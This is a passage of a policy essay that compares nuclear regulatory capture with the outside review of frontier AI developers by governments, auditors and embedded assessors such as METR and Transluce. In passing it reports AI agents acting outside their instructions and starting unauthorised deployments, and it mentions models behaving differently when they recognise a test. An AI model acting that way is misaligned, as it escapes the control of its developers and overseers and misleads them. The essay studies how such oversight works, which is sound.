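A more familiar remedy is to stop officials from moving between the regulator and the industry. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, tested the reasoning behind this on Australian nursing-home inspectors. They found three distinct attitudes that are often lumped together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems firms have in meeting standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have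 less tough attitudes. Hoping for a future industry job predicted the other two attitudes, but having come from the industry did not.

Inspectors' attitudes, past jobs and hoped-for jobs explained little about how toughly they enforced the rules. Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture depends more on the situation than on a person's career, and that banning moves into or out of the industry is a flawed policy. Tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency over time. If the same is true elsewhere, a regulator could become more lenient even if no company influenced the inspectors who stayed.

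A nursing home is very different from a reactor, and an inspector there can see neglect without relying on the owner's calculations. Other evidence gives more reason to worry that the prospect of an industry job influences regulators. In *Revolving Doors and Regulatory Capture*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted considerably more patents to firms that later hired them. Patent offices make so many similar decisions that a researcher can detect a modest bias. A nuclear regulator makes too few decisions, and they vary too much, for the same method to work well.

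In theory, such a tilt needs no agreement between officials and companies. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) note that both can learn from past hiring that leniency is rewarded, so investigators will find no incriminating document. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires evidence of what the industry intended, so a regulator could favour its officials' future employers for decades without meeting it. But De Chiara and Schwarz also warn that closing the revolving door causes other inefficiencies. A shortage of experienced staff had already forced Japan to allow exceptions to the NRA's no-return rule.

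### More regulators, or better ones

Some economists recommend dividing the oversight of an industry among several regulators, because a company would then have to strike a corrupt bargain with each one. Moss and Carpenter contrast this advice with the work of Nolan McCarty, who argues that in complex industries the problem may be ambiguous information and a lack of experts. Splitting a small pool of experts between two agencies would then make both more dependent on the industry. Japan had such a division before 2011, with the NSC checking NISA's reviews, but both agencies were short of specialists and the NSC did not correct NISA.

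McCarty recommends making the careers and training of regulators' key staff less dependent on the industry. In the same volume, a comparison of American agencies supports this, since the public health agencies that had developed their own scientific expertise were more independent than the bureau that oversees gun dealers. Other contributors suggest appointing official devil's advocates inside an agency. Such a person could have questioned the NSC's secretariat in 1992, when it was collecting only the arguments against a blackout rule.

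Courts help less with deferred problems, because they generally review a rule only after an agency has issued it and someone with the right to sue has challenged it. Two legal scholars have therefore proposed that the White House office that reviews draft regulations also review agencies' inaction. They think this office is hard to capture because it deals with every industry. It would have been well placed to ask about generic issues that had gone unresolved for years. But it also answers to the president, who since 2025 has been able to use it to influence the NRC's rules, so it could protect a regulator from industry while exposing it to political direction.

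### Complexity and muddle without capture

Most of these remedies would not address the problem if the regulators were never captured. Another explanation is that officials had to judge extremely complicated machines, mostly on evidence from the companies that built them, and worked in organisations that lost track of what their own staff knew. Even officials with no sympathy for the industry would have missed warnings in those conditions. Their mistakes would also have looked like favouritism, because a company saves money when a regulator overlooks a danger and imposes no new requirement.

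An aircraft accident shows how easily a shared failure to foresee a risk can be mistaken for regulatory capture. In 2007 inspectors found many Southwest Airlines planes violating a safety directive, and an FAA official had been so close to the airline's managers that the agency had warned the airline of inspections in advance. In April 2011 part of the skin tore off another Southwest plane in flight. According to Reiss, the accident investigators found that the airline had carried out its inspections, and that nobody at the airline, the manufacturer or the FAA had believed that this part of the plane could fail. But anyone who knew about the 2007 case would have suspected that the FAA had again been too close to the airline.

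The nuclear cases contain several failures of this kind. No company had a reason to block the 1977 warning from Davis-Besse, and none had a chance to block the American precautions, because NISA never passed them on. Companies also suffered badly from what their regulators missed, as FirstEnergy did in 2002. A sensible company that controlled its regulator would have wanted to hear about such a danger early.

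Some of the evidence about staffing is disputed. Brookings saw no sign in 2011 that NISA lacked resources, but the government's Investigation Committee found the agency overstretched and short of expertise. The committee had more time and better access, so its finding is more convincing, and it supports the rival explanation.

This reading accounts for Three Mile Island better than capture does. It also explains much of what happened at Davis-Besse in 2001, where NRC staff suspected leaks but disagreed about how much proof they needed to close a plant. It explains less about the Fukushima upgrades. NISA did not learn TEPCO's highest tsunami estimate until four days before the disaster, but it had known since 2006 that water at the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity.

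Ignorance and poor organisation do not explain cases where officials understood a danger and looked for reasons not to address it. The NSC's secretariat did this when it asked the power companies to argue against a rule on long blackouts.

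## Whether reviewers of frontier AI share these weaknesses

Companies can train and release frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, without first getting an American, British or European regulator to accept a safety case. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google write their own safety frameworks, in which they state which dangers they test for and how they will respond to any they find. A growing number of outsiders review those frameworks or the evidence behind them. As of December 2026, none of these reviewers can refuse approval in advance, and only the European Union can order a company to withdraw a model after release.

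Some reviewers work for governments. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside assessors into their offices. The best known of these assessors is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It is funded by donations, though companies also give it free use of their models.

| Reviewer | Who appoints and pays | What it may see | What it may publish | What it can stop |
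|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Documents it demands; models it evaluates | Findings, minus trade secrets | Can have a model restricted or withdrawn, but not refuse it in advance |
| US and UK government institutes | Their governments | What companies agree to share | Research, within those agreements | Nothing |
| California, under SB 53 | The state | Published frameworks, incident reports, risk summaries | Anonymised summaries | Nothing, but can seek fines |
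| Auditors under the White House accord | The company | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Nothing |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic admits it; donors pay | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Its findings, after redactions | Nothing |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI selects them; terms of payment vary | Agreed models and records | Reports, after redactions | Nothing |

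### Governments and the White House accord

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can demand documents from the developer of a large model, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. NISA never had such clear power over old reactors. But a developer may release a model before the Commission reviews it, so the Commission has to find any problems afterwards.

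California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. No state official judges whether a framework is good enough, so a company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

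The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute both have staff who can test advanced models, sometimes before release. Their access depends on the companies' consent.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and on 3 December they agreed on deadlines. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, each company will form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the January date.

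*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline before its auditor had examined any models. The new controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", but nobody has yet fully defined those areas, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

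### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic went further than the accord requires. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto what the researchers publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

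These terms are much better than the earlier ones. Five days after the announcement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it had begun under an older agreement. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing.

Wider access has not let the public see more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the categories it announced in October, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. That reason is believable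 and arguably good, but readers have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, the evaluation groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff, each of whom OpenAI had to approve, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce accepts no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's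 board will receive the full version of the report.

Apollo Research agreed not to publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this unusual condition. It protects OpenAI from gossip, but it may also keep a danger that an employee points out in conversation out of the report. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

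Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for taking a voluntary step but has not yet kept Altman's promise. Because the promise was also voluntary, the assessors cannot enforce it.

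### How AI review compares on the eight features

Governments that review AI also want to gain an advantage from it, so they have a dual mandate. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the December dates. When the Commerce Department renamed its AI institute in 2025, it also told the institute to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The EU's AI Office both promotes and polices European AI. American officials had similar reasons for speeding up reactor development in the 1950s. METR and Transluce have no duty to promote AI, which is one advantage of using nonprofits as reviewers.

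Reviews that come after the company has spent its money are probably a worse problem for AI than for reactors. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only a finished model shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then the developer has paid for the training, and the model is losing value. If a company expects a new model to stay ahead of its rivals for six months, a review that delays the release by one month uses up a sixth of that lead. A reactor licensed for 40 years loses about a five-hundredth of its working life in the same month. But a developer can often correct a model with more training or an added filter, which is far cheaper than rebuilding part of a power plant.

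Late tests also miss problems that arise during development. Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the incident arose much earlier. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so the argument served its interests, but the point about timing still holds. The new pilots partly address this problem. Apollo will examine versions of OpenAI's models saved during training, and METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour.

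AI developers have more control over the scope of review than reactor companies had. The owners of Three Mile Island Unit 2 proposed which equipment counted as safety-related, but the NRC wrote the rules that applied to it. An AI developer drafts the risk categories in its own framework, sets the thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and can revise the framework later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also published four areas and seven principles to guide outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. METR can choose its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one agreed training run.

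Europe is a partial exception. The EU's Code of Practice for large models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, names four kinds of risk that every signatory must assess, including loss of control over a model and help with cyberattacks. Each developer still chooses most of the tests and proposes how much risk is acceptable.

Reviewers depend on the developer's information at least as much as nuclear regulators do. For example, Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below double and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private figures. The public statement was literally true, but an estimate 1.5 per cent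 below double, with a wide margin of error, gives little assurance that the actual speed-up was less than double. METR could point this out only because it had read both versions.

METR also checked the company's reading of its own threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. NISA, by contrast, accepted the civil engineers' tsunami method without checking it. METR could publish the disagreement, but it had no power to make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed.

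Sometimes even the developer lacks the information. Сизов notes that since late August 2026, a new case of AI agents acting outside their instructions has come to light every week or two. Some of the reports he links to describe OpenAI's agents acting without the company's knowledge. California requires developers to report incidents, but they cannot report those they have not noticed.

Putting off difficult problems is easier in AI because no licence depends on solving them. The NRC let companies run plants while generic issues stayed open, but it could in principle have withheld the next licence. An assessor who finds that OpenAI's tests miss some kinds of deception can only report it. Developers sometimes slow down voluntarily, but they also decide when to speed up again. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing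 some training in 2026 to improve safety.

Whether an AI model can be backfitted depends on how the company released it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user overnight, which no utility could do to a reactor. But a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall the copies. The law on backfitting is stronger in Europe than elsewhere, since the AI Act requires developers to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance by August 2027.

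Past assurances have had less influence on reviewers of AI than on Japan's nuclear regulators, because governments have approved no frontier models and so have no approvals to defend. But a new danger may contradict what the companies have told customers, investors and the state of California. An assessor who has publicly called a company's risks low might also find it awkward to reverse that judgment.

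Outsiders can challenge an AI developer much more easily than they could challenge the operators in the nuclear cases. Any competent researcher can test a released model and publish the results for others to check by repeating the test. The public had no way to inspect the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio. But outsiders can't examine models that companies use only internally, which may be more capable than anything on sale. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a clean result from the public version is weaker evidence than it seems.

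### Whether the assessors are too close

Even a reviewer with few powers can lend a company its reputation, so the company may gain by choosing a friendly one. SE Gyges makes this charge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR isn't independent of Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, since an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest.

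Kwak's account of cultural capture gives some reason to take Gyges's concern about social ties seriously, since frontier AI is the kind of complex subject in which Kwak expected such ties to matter most. But if the people who understand frontier models mostly know one another, a rule against social ties would exclude many qualified reviewers. Gyges's objection about authority is stronger. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't tell its examiners to leave.

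METR has described how dependence on goodwill affected an earlier project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human permission. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and could not veto the final report. But METR let any company withdraw silently, so readers can't know whether a fifth one joined and left. It also set a high bar for disputing redactions, partly to keep good relations with the companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

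Any careful editor might have made the last of these choices. A company's ability to withdraw silently is more worrying, because the company with the worst results would be the one to leave. Even so, the report reached the uncomfortable conclusion that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments, though not robust ones. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold is also evidence against the idea that METR simply approves what it sees.

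Money could become a stronger influence. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reason to want models released and trusted. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. American reactor companies also paid for their own inspectorate, INPO, but they shared the cost and all stood to lose from an accident at any one of them.

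The revolving door also has a corporate version, in which an AI company buys an assessor. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that hopes for such an offer has a reason not to offend the buyer, although Goodfire's refusal suggests that it valued its independence or its prospects more than the offer. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

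None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture. The companies set the assessors' terms to suit themselves, which meets the definition's requirement of industry action and perhaps of intent, but there is no pattern of assessors turning away from the public interest as a result. A company would also gain relatively little by capturing a reviewer while reviewers can't stop anything.

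### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

Frontier AI has no agreed design basis, meaning no agreed set of accidents that a developer must guard against. Cotra argues that talk of auditing is premature because there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. Without a standard, an auditor can check only whether a company did what it said it would do.

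Without an agreed list of what to test, capture is also harder to prove. Carpenter and Moss require a benchmark for the public interest, and two honest experts may disagree widely about how much testing the public needs. But an agreed list can also narrow what reviewers look for. The NRC required companies to analyse single failures, and reviewers then paid too little attention to the combination of failures that wrecked Unit 2. AI assessors who have no official list are at least free to look for failures that nobody has anticipated.

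The speed of AI development puts reviewers at a disadvantage in nearly every respect. METR published its review of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. A reactor review that short would be fast, but an AI developer may have replaced its best model by then. An 18-month review like the one the NRC gave Long Mott would be useless for most AI models, and rigorous review would have to follow the company's methods from one model to the next. The one benefit of this speed is that a regulator of AI can see the results of a bad decision and correct it within months, provided that the harm was reversible, whereas a mistake in a reactor's design may stay in place for decades.

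Several jurisdictions oversee the same developers, which should make capture harder. A company that persuaded US federal officials to ask nothing would still have to give documents to the EU and report incidents to California. This protection is weaker if everyone relies on the same people. METR assesses Anthropic and OpenAI, works with Britain's AI Security Institute, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. If three reviewers each have a one in five chance of missing a danger, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it in one case out of 125. If all three use the same flawed test, they may all miss it in one case out of five.

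### Research on capture in AI policy

Most research on the subject so far describes how influence might work without measuring its effects. In the best-known study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about which outcomes would count as capture and how companies pursue them. The experts worried mainly that companies would bring about weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. These outcomes are closer to Carpenter and Moss's corrosive capture than to the barriers against competitors that Stigler described.

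Fifteen of the 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine information management. Seven described cultural capture through status. These counts reflect which channels the experts thought of, and don't measure how often companies used them or whether they worked. Experts may also notice public lobbying more easily than friendships with officials. Wei and colleagues recommended building technical expertise in government and civil society, and finding independent funding for people who study AI.

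In 2025 two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that AI developers had their own workshops with the experts leading the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, while most of the roughly 1,000 other participants had far less opportunity to contribute. Officials may have needed those meetings, because the developers knew most about the tests they would have to run. The complaint establishes that the developers had privileged access, but a finding of capture would require showing which provisions they weakened and that the public was worse off for it.

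The assessors' own disclosures may be more useful than interviews. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits on its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined. If several assessors keep such records for a few years, researchers could see whether companies refuse more often when the results are likely to embarrass them, without having to wait for an accident as nuclear historians did.

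### Whether to have approval at all

Some people draw the opposite lesson from the nuclear cases and think governments should not create an approval regime for AI. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman urged a Senate committee to support an agency that would license the most capable models, and critics suspected that he wanted protection from smaller rivals. Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" argues that industries with enough political power will seek to use regulation to keep out competitors. A company with thousands of employees can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and licence holders may lobby to make new licences harder to get. Outsiders would also have trouble telling whether a regulator that favoured established developers was captured or knew more about them.

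The other objection is that approval can mislead people, who will keep relying on a licence even if the regulator has stopped asking hard questions. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models have a dangerous flaw, and that a partly captured regulator catches four of them. Six flawed models then reach the public instead of ten. But if hospitals and power companies trust approved models with more important work, each remaining flaw may do more damage. If the average damage per flaw rises by more than two-thirds, the public is worse off than without approval.

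The main reply is Moss and Carpenter's distinction between weak and strong capture. A regulator under some industry influence may still do more good than harm, as the NRC did when it got Davis-Besse inspected six weeks ahead of schedule, though later than its engineers had wanted. In Moss and Carpenter's formula, the benefits minus the costs and the losses to capture, *B − K − C*, must not fall below a threshold, *η*. For AI, *η* should not be zero, because approval would replace or add to the voluntary reviews that already exist. Suppose those reviews are worth 20 on some scale. An approval regime with benefits of 100, costs of 40 and losses to capture of 45 would be worth only 15, so the country would have done better to keep the voluntary reviews.

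Nobody can fill in these numbers for AI, but the formula shows what the disagreement is about. Those who fear capture have to argue both that *C* would be large and that the alternatives would suffer less from capture. The second claim is difficult to defend because a company can also influence a disclosure law or a voluntary auditor, and an auditor it can dismiss is presumably easier to influence than an official it can't. Abolishing approval because companies might weaken it would also immediately give them what they would otherwise have to lobby for.

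The stronger arguments against immediate approval have little to do with capture. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine these arguments by comparing frontier AI with products the US Food and Drug Administration approves. They consider whether a regulator could require minimum experiments and make a licence depend on the results. A drug is a definite substance, and trials can estimate its side effects. By contrast, a developer can alter an AI model after approval, other companies build products on it, and harm can spread beyond the people who chose to use it. Nobody can put sensible probabilities on some of the worst outcomes.

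Carpenter and Ezell concluded that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly. Their analysis was conceptual, was written when outside assessors had far less access than they do now, and doesn't rule out other forms of approval. They suggested that governments learn from lighter kinds of regulation and improve the tests first. A regulator that can't tell a good safety case from a bad one will have to approve or refuse nearly everything, with or without lobbying.

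Waiting to legislate is also risky, because the tests and habits that develop during the voluntary period will probably become the starting point for any later law. Developers now choose most of the tests, decide who may see the results and can withdraw from the arrangement. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission left severe-accident measures to the power companies in 1992, and by the time regulators moved to make such measures compulsory, the companies had plants and past assurances to defend.
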